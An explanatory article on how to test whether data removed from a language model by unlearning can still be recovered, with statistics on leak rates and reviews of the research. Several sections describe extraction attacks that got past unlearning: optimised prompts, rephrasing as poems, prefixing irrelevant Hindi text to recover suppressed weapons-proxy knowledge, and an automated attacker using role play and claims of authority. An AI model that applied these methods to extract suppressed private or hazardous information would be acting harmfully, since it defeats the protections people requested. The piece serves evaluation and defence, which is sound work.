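# Testing and proof: what can show that removed data is unrecoverable from a language model

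## What does it mean to say that removed data cannot be recovered?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers build it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions fit a very large body of training text. If some of that text later turns out to be a problem, they can try machine unlearning, which means changing the trained model so that it behaves as if specified data had not been in its training set. The developer usually tests the changed model by asking it some questions. If none of the answers reveals the data, that alone does not show that nobody can recover it.

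Privacy requests gave the field much of its early motivation. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand, with exceptions, that a company delete their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take the article to cover models trained on the data as well, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes that reading as still open to debate. Copyright holders also have complaints, and some developers want models to lack knowledge that helps a user build a biological or chemical weapon. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) notes that Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024, a decision overturned after a court challenge, and that several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over their copyrighted content.

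Deleting a record from a database is easy because the record is stored in one place. In a trained model, every example changes many weights, and nobody can identify the ones that hold a given phone number. A developer can instead divide the training data into the forget set, which is the data to be removed, and the retain set, which is everything else. Training a new model from scratch on the retain set alone produces the retrained model, whose weights the forget set cannot have affected. The retrained model is the usual standard of comparison, but retraining a large model is often prohibitively expensive. Most unlearning methods therefore alter the existing weights, and the result is called the unlearned model.

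Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. Comparing one unlearned model with one retrained model would therefore mean little. Exact unlearning, as Xu and colleagues define it, requires the distribution of models that unlearning can produce to equal the distribution that retraining can produce. They add that agreement on a finite set of prompts does not meet this requirement. Certified unlearning is weaker, requiring a proof that the two distributions differ by no more than a stated amount.

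### Removing influence, removing knowledge, suppressing outputs

People use the word "removal" for at least three outcomes, and achieving one does not guarantee the others. Bogen and colleagues mainly distinguish removal, which concerns the effect of training data on the weights, from suppression, which stops the model from stating information that its weights may still hold. Their list of possible targets makes it useful to also distinguish the influence of particular examples from knowledge in general.

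Removing the influence of a training document, such as one that gives Susan's phone number, means getting to weights that the document never shaped. The document is a definite piece of text, so a developer can find it and take it out before retraining. Knowledge is harder to define as a target, because a model can hold information that no document states by picking up patterns across many documents. For a target such as "Spiderman", there is no agreed list of the training examples responsible. The problem is worse when knowledge is removed for safety. A high-school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, as Bogen and colleagues point out, and few people would want to remove high-school chemistry from a model.

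The image generator CommonCanvas is an example of influence removal without suppression. Its training images all carry Creative Commons licences, so it amounts to a model retrained without the unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse. The data still included people's own photographs, some of them showing the character, and the generator still produces a recognisable Mickey Mouse. An output filter, a separate component that blocks unwanted text before the user sees it, provides suppression without influence removal. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, and it may need to contain information about the forbidden material to recognise it.

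According to Bogen and colleagues, most methods called unlearning for generative models are suppression methods. Suppression may be all that some requesters need. In 2019, for example, the Court of Justice of the European Union required Google to keep certain personal information out of its search results in the member states, without necessarily requiring deletion from the underlying storage. But suppression does not justify telling requesters that the information has left the model.

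### A finite list and every possible strategy

A probe is a test query put to the model, and a probe set is the finite collection of queries in an evaluation. (Many papers use "probe" to mean a small model trained to read information from a network's internal activations, but "activation classifier" is a clearer name for that.) An elicitation strategy is any procedure for getting information out of a model, such as prompting it, sampling the same prompt thousands of times, training it further, or reading or editing its internals. An evaluation gives a negative result when none of the strategies tried recovered the removed information.

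Write *s*₁ to *s*ₙ for the strategies that an evaluator tried, and *S* for all the strategies open to an attacker. Two statements are then easy to confuse:

- For every *s* in the list *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, the strategy *s* recovers nothing.
- For every *s* in *S*, the strategy *s* recovers nothing.

The evaluator can check the statement about the list by trying every strategy on it. A single successful strategy refutes the statement about *S*, but proving it by testing would require trying every member of *S*. A longer list improves the evaluation, sometimes a lot, but still doesn't prove the statement about *S* if it leaves out any member.

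Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, distinguish behavioural forgetting, which a fixed test can show, from information inaccessibility, which a privacy claim needs. They illustrate the difference with TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. After unlearning some of these facts from Llama 3 in English, they statistically compared its answers with those of a reference model trained only on the data to be kept. The unlearned model passed in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi written in its own script. An evaluator who tested only the first four would have found no evidence that the facts remained.

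Lizzo and Heck take this as a case of information that remains accessible, which is slightly more than the evidence supports. A failed comparison shows that the unlearned model differs detectably from the reference, but not that an attacker could extract the facts in Hindi. The models in their wider study also generally had lower utility in that script. Still, one failure is enough to refute the claim that "it passes however one phrases the question".

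Programmers faced the same problem long before language models. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) states it this way: "Program testing can be used to show the presence of bugs ..." Dijkstra's example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. It had 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, about 18 million billion. Each multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Any feasible sample covers almost none of the inputs and can miss whole classes of critical cases. Yet users rightly expect every multiplication to be correct, because nobody knows in advance which ones they will need.

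Taken literally, the remark goes too far. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has finitely many inputs, running it on all of them can prove it correct. Language models also have finitely many possible prompts, because each model limits prompt length, but there are far too many to test. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a model with a vocabulary of nearly 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows roughly 10⁴⁵⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. If an attacker can retrain the model on any data instead of only sending prompts, nobody even has a list of the possibilities to test.

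In *Structured programming*, a working document of August 1969, Dijkstra repeated the remark and concluded that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program's text, so the device no longer had to be treated as a closed box. This is the idea behind formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a precisely stated property for every input in a stated domain.

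A small example in the *Notes* shows how a proof can cover infinitely many inputs that nobody has run. A program holds two numbers, *r* and *d*. It halves *d*, and then, if the new *d* is no larger than *r*, subtracts *d* from *r*. The claim is that if 0 ≤ *r* < *d* held before, it holds afterwards. After the halving, *r* is at least 0 and less than twice the new *d*, which leaves two cases. If *d* ≤ *r*, subtracting *d* makes *r* at least 0 and less than *d*. If *d* > *r*, the program does nothing more and the claim already holds.

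The proof also assumes that halving is exact. On a machine that drops remainders, *d* = 3 and *r* = 2 become *d* = 1 and *r* = 1, and the claim is false. A proof about unlearning would need the same three things: a property stated exactly (which itself takes some care), a domain of strategies, and assumptions that hold for the real model.

### Why recovery needs a baseline

Suppose an evaluator asks an unlearned model a question and the removed fact comes out. Has unlearning failed? Not necessarily.

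When an evaluation appears to recover removed information, its prompt may have supplied that information, which is called information injection. A prompt can do this openly by mentioning the fact. A long string of tokens that an optimiser has tuned to elicit the fact can also supply it without anyone noticing, a possibility that Feng and colleagues measured. The model may also have guessed. A model that has learned the usual format of phone numbers can produce a particular number it never saw. Or the model may combine the prompt with patterns from other people's data. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who supplies someone's address and demographic details and gets a correct inference about that person's health from a model retrained without any of that person's records.

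In each case the retrained model could do the same, and it is by construction free of the forget set. So recovery has to mean obtaining removed information from the unlearned model beyond what the same strategy obtains from the retrained model. If *A*(*s*, *M*) is the share of attempts in which strategy *s* gets the fact out of model *M*, then

recovery(*s*) = *A*(*s*, unlearned model) − *A*(*s*, retrained model).

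To illustrate the subtraction, suppose Ana Keller asks a developer to delete the fact that she works for a firm called Norvane. The developer finds every document that states it and puts those documents in the forget set. The retain set still contains the facts that Ana Keller works at the Pier Street laboratory and that Norvane employs everyone who works there. Anyone who knows both facts can deduce her employer. An evaluator who has the resources to retrain a model then runs four strategies a hundred times each on both the retrained model and the developer's model. The figures in this example are invented.

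| Strategy | Unlearned model names Norvane | Retrained model names Norvane | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for her employer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ask where she works, then who employs the staff there | 84 | 84 | 0 |
| Mention her employer in the prompt, then ask | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Ask for her employer in another language | 40 | 1 | 39 points |

The retrained model's column shows that only the translated question reveals anything the unlearning method left behind. The model can answer the two-step question because of documents that nobody asked the developer to remove. Without that column, the two-step question would look like the more serious leak of the two.

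Ana Keller may reasonably not care, because she wanted her employer kept private and anyone can learn it from the model in two questions. For this fact, the developer has met a request to remove the influence of certain documents, but even retraining does not meet a request to remove the knowledge. Some researchers share her view. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) sets a stricter standard, called deep unlearning, which requires that the target fact cannot be deduced, under a given set of rules, from the facts the model retains. Unlearning that removes the fact but leaves the means of deducing it counts as superficial.

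Strict rules miss many inferences because much real inference is only probable. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) give the example of guessing that someone is a company's chief executive from reports that the person oversees operations, attends board meetings and signs executive decisions. They replace the rules with a judge that scores how strongly the remaining facts support the target fact, and they call the target unlearned when the score stays below a chosen threshold. In their experiments, related facts that the model held with low confidence could still undo the unlearning, and the usual evaluations overstated its success.

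Giving Ana Keller what she wants would mean breaking every chain of reasoning that leads to the information she wants removed. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) treat each chain as being as strong as its weakest link. If the model's confidence is 0.9 in the fact about her workplace and 0.6 in the fact about Norvane's staff, the chain has strength 0.6, and weakening either fact breaks it. Their method picks the set of facts that breaks every chain with the least total loss, using the model's confidence in a fact to estimate the loss from deleting it. Confidence is a rough guide to a fact's value. Here the method would delete the fact about Norvane, which is also true of all her colleagues, and keep the one that concerns only her.

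Deep unlearning also relies on a finite list, so it leaves intact any chain of supporting facts that the search misses. Wei and colleagues look for supporting facts near the target in a public knowledge base, following chains of limited length. Wang and colleagues search the model's own answers and internal activations, and accept that finding all the related knowledge is infeasible.

The retrained model also has weaknesses as a baseline. Deciding what belongs in the forget set can be close to arbitrary. For example, a developer who removes the copyrighted pictures of Spiderman still has to decide whether to remove photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Some requests are to remove a fact or a skill rather than particular training documents, so there is no definite set of data to leave out. The largest models are so expensive to retrain that hardly anyone does it, and researchers often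 work instead with small invented data sets like TOFU, for which a reference model is cheap to train. Evaluators without a retrained model can still use the definition to identify what they are estimating.

### What the attacker can reach

"Every strategy" needs a limit. Without one, the claim is hopeless, since an attacker with unlimited means could find Ana Keller's employer elsewhere and train the model on it. (This would not count as recovery, because the retrained model would learn it just as well.) The limit is set by a threat model, a description of the attacker's access, knowledge and budget. If *S* is the set of strategies that the threat model allows, the full claim is that recovery(*s*) is at most some small tolerance for every *s* in *S*. Access matters most, and it comes in roughly three grades.

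An attacker with only query access sends prompts and reads the replies, as any customer of a chat service does. Filters make extraction harder, and the developer can limit the number of attempts. The service may also hold the data outside the weights, in a search index, a cache or a stored memory of earlier conversations. Xu and colleagues therefore stress that a result about the model alone does not apply to the whole service.

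Some interfaces also return the probabilities the model uses to choose its next token, which can reveal information that is missing from the text. A model might answer "I don't know" to the question about Ana Keller and still assign Norvane a probability of 20 per cent and every other firm less than 1 per cent. Wei and colleagues use these probabilities in their evaluation. They present the model with candidate facts and the options yes, no and unknown, then measure its confidence from the adjusted probabilities of the three options.

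An attacker who holds the weights can do all of this. They can also fine-tune the model (train it further on a small set of examples), use activation classifiers and edit the network directly, with no one counting the attempts. Each grade of access includes the weaker ones, since the weights determine the probabilities and the probabilities determine the replies. A proof against an attacker with the weights would therefore also cover the other two, but failing to recover the data through queries doesn't show that it can't be recovered from the weights. Developers who publish their weights also can't rely on filters because, as Bogen and colleagues note, an open-weight model cannot enforce such safeguards by itself, and whoever runs it has to add them.

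## What does a test with no recoveries show in numbers?

Suppose an evaluator asks an unlearned model for Ana Keller's employer 1,000 times in the same words, and no answer names Norvane. The model chooses each token partly at random, so the next answer might still contain the name. The test therefore puts an upper limit on the leak rate *p*, the chance that any one answer names Norvane, but can't show that *p* is zero.

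One answer avoids the name with probability 1 − *p*. If the answers are independent, all *n* of them avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as *p* grows. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the leak rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so if none of *n* answers contains a leak, the upper limit on the leak rate is close to 3/*n* when *n* is more than a few dozen. For 1,000 clean answers, the limit is 0.3 per cent. An evaluator who always calculates limits this way will set them below the true leak rate at most 5 per cent of the time. This does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that this particular model leaks less than 0.3 per cent of the time, because that probability also depends on how likely a leak seemed before the test.

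At a leak rate of 0.3 per cent, an attacker who draws another 1,000 answers has a 95 per cent chance of at least one leak. To keep an attacker's chance of even one success in *N* attempts below 5 per cent, the leak rate has to be below about 0.05/*N*. Confirming a rate that low takes about 58*N* clean answers, so the evaluator has to sample about 58 times as much as the attacker.

A test that finds no leaks does not need a retrained model as a baseline. Recovery can never exceed the leak rate, so an upper limit on the leak rate is also an upper limit on recovery. The baseline becomes necessary once some answers leak. This assumes that the evaluator recognises every leak, which needs to be checked separately.

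### Random answers and the choice of prompts

The test result depends on chance through both the model's random choice of tokens and the evaluator's choice of prompts. Asking one question 1,000 times measures only the randomness of the answers. An evaluator could instead draw 1,000 prompts at random from some population and ask each once. The limit is again 0.3 per cent, but for the average leak rate over that population. That average can be low even if some prompts leak every time. If one prompt in 1,000 always leaks and the rest never do, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37 per cent chance of missing every leaking prompt.

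Many unlearning evaluations use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, so asking the same question 1,000 times gives the same answer every time. Chat services usually sample instead, choosing each token at random according to its probability. The temperature setting controls how readily the model picks less probable tokens, and the top-p setting limits each choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities together add up to *p*.

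Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, propose a limit for sampled answers that also works when some of them leak. If *S* of *n* answers leak, the limit is the leak rate at which *S* or fewer leaks would have had only a small probability α. Statisticians call this the Clopper-Pearson bound and write it as

*B*(1 − α; *S* + 1, *n* − *S*),

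the point below which a beta distribution with those two parameters has 1 − α of its probability. With no leaks and α at 5 per cent, it is the formula for a clean run.

Scholten and colleagues tried this on a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had altered to remove its knowledge of Harry Potter. Under greedy decoding, the removal appeared to have worked. They then sampled 1,024 answers to each question, counted an answer as a leak if it contained the question's keyword, and set α at 1 per cent. A question with no leaks would have had an upper limit of 0.45 per cent on the probability of a leak, but for 38 per cent of the questions the limit was above 10 per cent. A limit that high takes about 80 leaks in 1,024 answers, so a wide margin of error can't explain it. Lucky guesses might explain part of it, because a guess can contain the keyword and the comparison included no retrained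 model to show how often that happens.

Answers can also leak part of a fact. For scores between 0 and 1, Scholten and colleagues bound the chance that an answer scores above a given threshold by adding a margin of √(ln(1/α)/(2*n*)) to the observed share of answers above it. With their settings the margin is 4.7 percentage points, so a run with no score above the threshold still gives a limit of 4.7 per cent. That is ten times the limit for yes-or-no leaks, but it holds for every threshold at once. An evaluator who fixes one threshold in advance can count scores above it as leaks and use the tighter yes-or-no limit.

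Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that drawing many more samples can reveal answers that a short test misses, though they studied harmful answers rather than unlearned facts. They sent 313 harmful requests to five chat models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful greedy answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests, but with 10,000 samples per request, 74 per cent produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. Some of these could be errors by the automatic judge, since a judge that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 would mark 63 per cent of requests even if no answer were harmful. But if the judge errs equally often on every model, its errors account for no more than about 18 per cent of requests, the share marked for Olmo.

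### The cost of covering many prompts

A developer usually wants to make a claim about a whole list of questions, such as the 400 in one common forget set from TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. Suppose the claim is that the model leaks the answer to each question less than 0.1 per cent of the time. To support that claim for one question with 95 per cent confidence, the developer needs ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000, samples with no leak.

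Repeating this for all 400 questions could produce as many as 20 wrong limits on average, because each limit has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by 400. The chance that at least one limit is wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it stays at or below 5 per cent, even if the errors are related. Each question then needs ln(0.05/400) / ln 0.999, or about 9,000 clean samples, which makes 3.6 million in all.

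Generating and scoring 3.6 million answers is feasible for a small model. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a one-billion-parameter model generated 80,000 answers to the TOFU questions in ten minutes, and that scoring them took another thirty. At the same speed, all 3.6 million would take about 8 hours to generate and 22 to score. A larger model, or a judge that needs more computation, would take considerably longer.

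Requiring a run with no leaks is also a problem because leaks can occur even when the true leak rate is well below the target. A question with a true leak rate of 0.01 per cent, a tenth of the target, has a 59 per cent chance of leaking at least once in 9,000 answers. Over 400 such questions, at least one leak is practically certain. The evaluator would then have to use the Clopper-Pearson formula and collect more samples.

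Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, and sample from this altered version. They weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the altered model's probability. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the original model's rate of harmful answers if the altered model can produce every answer the original can. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

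The method needs access to the model's internals, and it works well only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. If the altered model rarely gives the kind of answer in which the original leaks data, a limited sample may contain none and the estimate will be too low. Angell and colleagues tested the method on harmful, sycophantic and hallucinated answers. To use it on unlearning, an evaluator would have to find an alteration that brings out the removed facts, and it is hard to check that an alteration does this when no one has seen the model leak them.

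### The worst of *k* answers

An attacker can ask a question many times and keep the most revealing answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues measure this risk with leak@k, the expected highest leakage score among *k* independent answers to a question, averaged over all questions. For a yes-or-no score, leak@k is the chance that at least one of the *k* answers leaks.

They estimate it from 200 samples per question. If *c* of *n* samples leak, the share of all possible groups of *k* samples that contain a leak is

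1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Two leaks in 200 samples give 1 per cent for *k* = 1 and 87 per cent for *k* = 128. On TOFU, a language model that judges whether one text implies another scored each answer, counting a leak when the answer implied the reference answer. With a temperature of 1 and no top-p restriction, Reisizadeh and colleagues found the following.

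| Model | leak@1 | leak@128 | Difference from retrained at 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 28.8% | 88.6% | +26.4 points |
| Retrained without the forget set | 16.9% | 62.2% | 0 |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% | +12.3 points |
| NPO with an entropy term | 24.6% | 76.4% | +14.2 points |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 55.2% | −7.0 points |
| RULE | 0.1% | 4.1% | −58.1 points |

NPO, or negative preference optimisation, lowers the probability of the forget-set answers relative to the original model, and BLUR-NPO is a variant. The entropy term, a remedy from Scholten and colleagues, makes answers about the forget set less varied. It did not reduce leakage here, though Scholten and colleagues had tested it on a different model with a different score. RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, repeatedly samples the model, adds the leaking answers to the forget set and unlearns again.

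Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting, but the retrained model's results support a weaker conclusion. That model never saw the invented authors, yet for 62 per cent of the questions at least one of its 128 answers counted as a leak. Some of these were presumably guesses, for instance at an author's genre, and others may be scoring errors. Subtracting the retrained model's rate at each sample size leaves NPO with a recovery of 3.7 points for one answer and 12.3 points for 128. Repeated sampling therefore exposes more of what NPO left behind, but most of NPO's 74.5 per cent leak rate with 128 answers isn't recovery. BLUR-NPO leaked less than the retrained model at both sample sizes.

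RULE's model hardly ever answered a question correctly within 128 attempts, although a model with no trace of the authors would often do so by luck. This suggests that RULE's model has learned to suppress the right answers.

Sampling can change the leak rate on individual questions while barely changing the average. NPO leaked on 19.0 per cent of questions under greedy decoding and in 20.5 per cent of sampled answers. These averages are close because sampling raised the leak rate to 10.7 per cent on questions that had been safe under greedy decoding and lowered it to 62.4 per cent on those that had leaked.

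Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. On TOFU, it stayed nearly constant as *k* grew when top-p was 0.2, even at a temperature of 1, but rose clearly when top-p was 1. A low top-p prevents the model from sampling the improbable first token of a removed answer. If that token does appear, the model often completes the answer, assigning increasing probability to the tokens that follow. Scholten and colleagues used a top-p of 0.9, so their limits do not cover an attacker who can set top-p to 1.

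Leak@k is an estimate with no safety margin. If none of the 200 answers to a question leaks, the formula gives zero for every *k*. But the 95 per cent upper limit on that question's leak rate is 1.5 per cent, and at that rate 128 answers would have an 85 per cent chance of including a leak. The average over all 400 questions varies much less. Across 25 repeats of the whole TOFU evaluation for one model, the standard deviation was below 0.7 points at every *k*.

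### Forecasting from tested prompts to rarer ones

Billions of prompts may reach a deployed model, and an evaluator can test only a small fraction of them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small random sample of prompts to try to predict how likely the worst prompt in a large collection is to produce a given unwanted output. They measure this likelihood, called the elicitation probability, for each prompt in the sample. When the output is a specific text, they can calculate its probability directly from the model's token probabilities. A prompt that has never produced the output might then have a probability of one in a million instead of zero, so a test with no failures can still show how close the model came to failing.

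They convert each probability *p* into a score ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. Let *F*(ψ) be the fraction of prompts that score above ψ. The method assumes that among the highest scores the logarithm of this fraction falls along a straight line:

ln *F*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the sample. To forecast the worst of *N* prompts, they set *F*(ψ) to 1/*N*, solve for ψ and convert the result back to a probability. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line, since the maxima of many distributions, though not all, behave this way.

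The test of the forecasts used 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. For four Claude models, samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts were used to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten missed by at least three orders of magnitude on average. The forecast was too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

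The forecast is useful for deciding where to look next, but it is weak evidence that no prompt leaks. It also assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates this assumption from that of a straight line and shows how it can fail. If some kind of prompt is common enough to appear in deployment but too rare to appear in the test, the line describes only the other prompts, and the forecast may be far too low.

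They tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the risk that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, a forecast based on 250 prompts underestimated the highest risk among another 2,050 by 1.8 orders of magnitude. They argue that a better forecasting formula can't always fix this, because a model's scores on common prompts may carry little information about its scores on rare ones. Their remedy is to fine-tune the model until the forecast fits, which reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a median factor of 3.3 for one small model. The improved forecast applies to the fine-tuned model, so a developer would have to deploy that version.

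Neither team tested unlearned models, but the problem could arise there too. Lizzo and Heck's model passed their comparison in English and failed it in Hindi written in its own script. If one user in 10,000 writes in that script, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90 per cent chance of containing none of them. The ten highest scores would then all come from other prompts, and the fitted line would be based on no Hindi prompts in that script.

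### When the attacker chooses the prompts

A leak rate estimated from randomly drawn prompts may not hold for an attacker, who has no reason to draw prompts at random. Suppose 1,000 prompts drawn from ordinary use, with one sampled answer each, produce no leaks. The average leak rate for ordinary prompts is then at most 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But 0.3 per cent of those prompts could still leak every time, and an attacker who finds one of them would succeed on the first attempt. The test sets no limit on the leak rate for prompts that ordinary users never send.

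Testing each prompt thousands of times doesn't solve this, because each of the 400 limits in the TOFU example applies to only one exact string of text. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording can change the probability that a request gets a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A limit of 0.1 per cent for one wording is therefore weak evidence about another. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds cover only fixed inputs. Jones and colleagues leave open how accurate their forecasts would be against attackers who adapt their prompts to the model.

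An evaluator could instead sample from an attacker's distribution, for example by running an automated attack 1,000 times with fresh random choices for each run. If every run fails, the same formula puts an upper limit of 0.3 per cent on that attack's success rate per run. The limit applies only to that attack with those settings, and an attacker who reads about the test can use a different one.

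## Why do attackers find prompts that the test set missed?

An evaluator writes a test set in advance and reports how the model does on all of it, while an attacker needs only one prompt that works. Attackers can learn from failed attempts, choose their prompts after the developer has finished, and ask for a fact in any form they like. Often the developer has also tuned the unlearning method to the kind of question the test contains.

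### Searching instead of sampling

Suppose a question about Ana Keller's employer involves five choices of wording, with ten options for each, and only one of the 100,000 possible prompts makes the unlearned model name Norvane. An evaluator who tests 1,000 of them at random has a 1 per cent chance of including that prompt. An attacker who can see the probability the model gives to "Norvane" can find the prompt in at most 50 attempts if each correct choice raises that probability a little, because the attacker can work out the five choices one at a time. If the probability doesn't change until all five choices are right, the attacker has no advantage over the evaluator.

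Real searches cover far more possibilities, too many to try at random. In one common type, a program adds a short string of tokens to the question and keeps changing the string to make a chosen reply more probable. It uses the model's weights to decide which changes to try. Attackers without the weights can have a second language model read each reply and rewrite the prompt.

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) used a second model to attack models that had undergone unlearning. They fine-tuned a small Llama 3.2 model on TOFU, then used four unlearning methods to remove what it had learned about two of the dataset's invented authors, who account for 40 questions. The attacking model wrote eight kinds of prompt, including role play, claims of authority and multiple choice, and rewrote the ones that failed. A third model scored how much of the reference answer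 each reply revealed, from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.2 counted as a success. The attack succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time against the original model.

| Method | Forget quality | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO, which also rewards plausible false answers | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU, which redirects internal activations | 0.765 | 84.3% |

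Forget quality comes from a statistical comparison with a reference model trained without data about the two authors. A value near 1 means the comparison found no sign of a difference, although with 40 questions it could miss a fairly large one.

Gupta and colleagues did not run the attack on the reference model, so their attack success rates do not measure how often removed data was recovered. In their main example, the SimNPO model correctly gave the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti as Kuwait City, but a model with no training data about him could guess that from his name. A lucky guess is much less likely to explain another reply, in which the AltPO model repeated word for word the reference answer about his winning the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize.

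The scoring was also unreliable. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and agreed with the automatic judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a false answer as a leak. It is unclear how much the searching contributed. Prompts that asked fairly directly for the answer, and were rewritten after a failure, succeeded 77.5 to 82.5 per cent of the time, but there is no score from the same judge for the plain questions to compare with. The experiment shows that some removed facts were still accessible, but not that three-quarters of them were.

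### The attacker moves last

A developer chooses an unlearning method, tests it and releases the model. The attacker then chooses a strategy for that particular model, and can look for one that the developer didn't test.

The history of ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), a method for removing a whole topic from a model, shows how attackers can find prompts that a test set missed. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) attacked their own models with optimised strings of 20 tokens, using questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that serves as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. The search found no string that made an ELM model write about the erased topic, even after more than 5,000 steps, but it succeeded on the original models within 200 steps.

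A much cruder attack succeeded the following year. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on the biology questions in WMDP. The attacks rephrased the questions, for example as poems or conversations, or put irrelevant text in front of them. The original model, Zephyr-7B, answered 66.5 per cent of the questions correctly and the ELM version about 30 per cent, while guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent. Putting irrelevant Hindi text in front of the question raised the ELM version's score to 57.3 per cent, which restored (57.3 − 25) / (66.5 − 25), or 78 per cent, of the original model's advantage over guessing.

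The Hindi text had nothing to do with the questions, so it can't have supplied the answers. Jang and colleagues do not know why it worked, but suggest that the way the model splits Hindi into tokens may disrupt the suppression. Their result is consistent with the failed search, which tried to make the model write about the topic rather than choose the right option. But it means that the failure of a sophisticated attack after 5,000 steps was poor evidence about whether a simple attack of another kind would work.

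A developer can now add Hindi text to the tests and train the next version to resist it. Attackers can then look for other prompts that the tests miss, and anyone who downloaded the earlier weights still has the vulnerable version.

The same prompts achieved little against the other seven methods. Scores for models treated with RMU and two other methods barely changed under any rephrasing, and those models kept most of their general ability. The remaining four methods also resisted, but they had lowered the models' scores on general knowledge, so some of the resistance may be lost ability. RMU's result also needs careful interpretation, because only 40 per cent of the model's replies were a valid option letter, and about 40 per cent of those were correct. Jang and colleagues scored each invalid reply as a guess worth 25 per cent, which lowers the total to about 30 per cent.

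RMU was the best defence in some tests and the worst of the four in the TOFU attack. The models, facts and scoring all differed, so it's unclear which difference mattered, but resistance in one setting doesn't guarantee resistance in another. Gupta and colleagues also compared which combinations of question and attack leaked most under each method. The correlations between methods ranged from −0.02 to 0.29, so a test list built from one method's failures would probably miss many of another method's failures.

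### One fact, many forms of question

Lizzo and Heck call any way of reaching the same information an "access path", such as a paraphrase, a translation, a different script or a deliberate extraction attack. Their multilingual version of TOFU has the same questions in English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, with Hindi and Chinese also written in Latin letters. Bilingual reviewers checked 400 examples in each version and accepted 96.5 per cent of those in Hindi script, so bad translation is unlikely to explain the results.

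The researchers removed a tenth of the authors with their own method, UNLEARN, the only one of the seven they compared that passed the forgetting test even in English. With Llama 3, unlearning in English passed in Hindi written in Latin letters but failed in Hindi script. The language and the facts are the same in both cases, but the characters differ, so the model receives different tokens. After unlearning in Hindi instead, the model passed in Hindi but not consistently in the other languages.

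The model's weights partly explain this. Lizzo and Heck found that the weight changes from learning the facts in different languages overlap heavily, with a smaller part specific to each language. Removing the shared part caused forgetting across languages, while removing a language-specific part mainly affected that language. A developer who unlearns only in English may therefore leave behind some of what the model uses to answer in Hindi.

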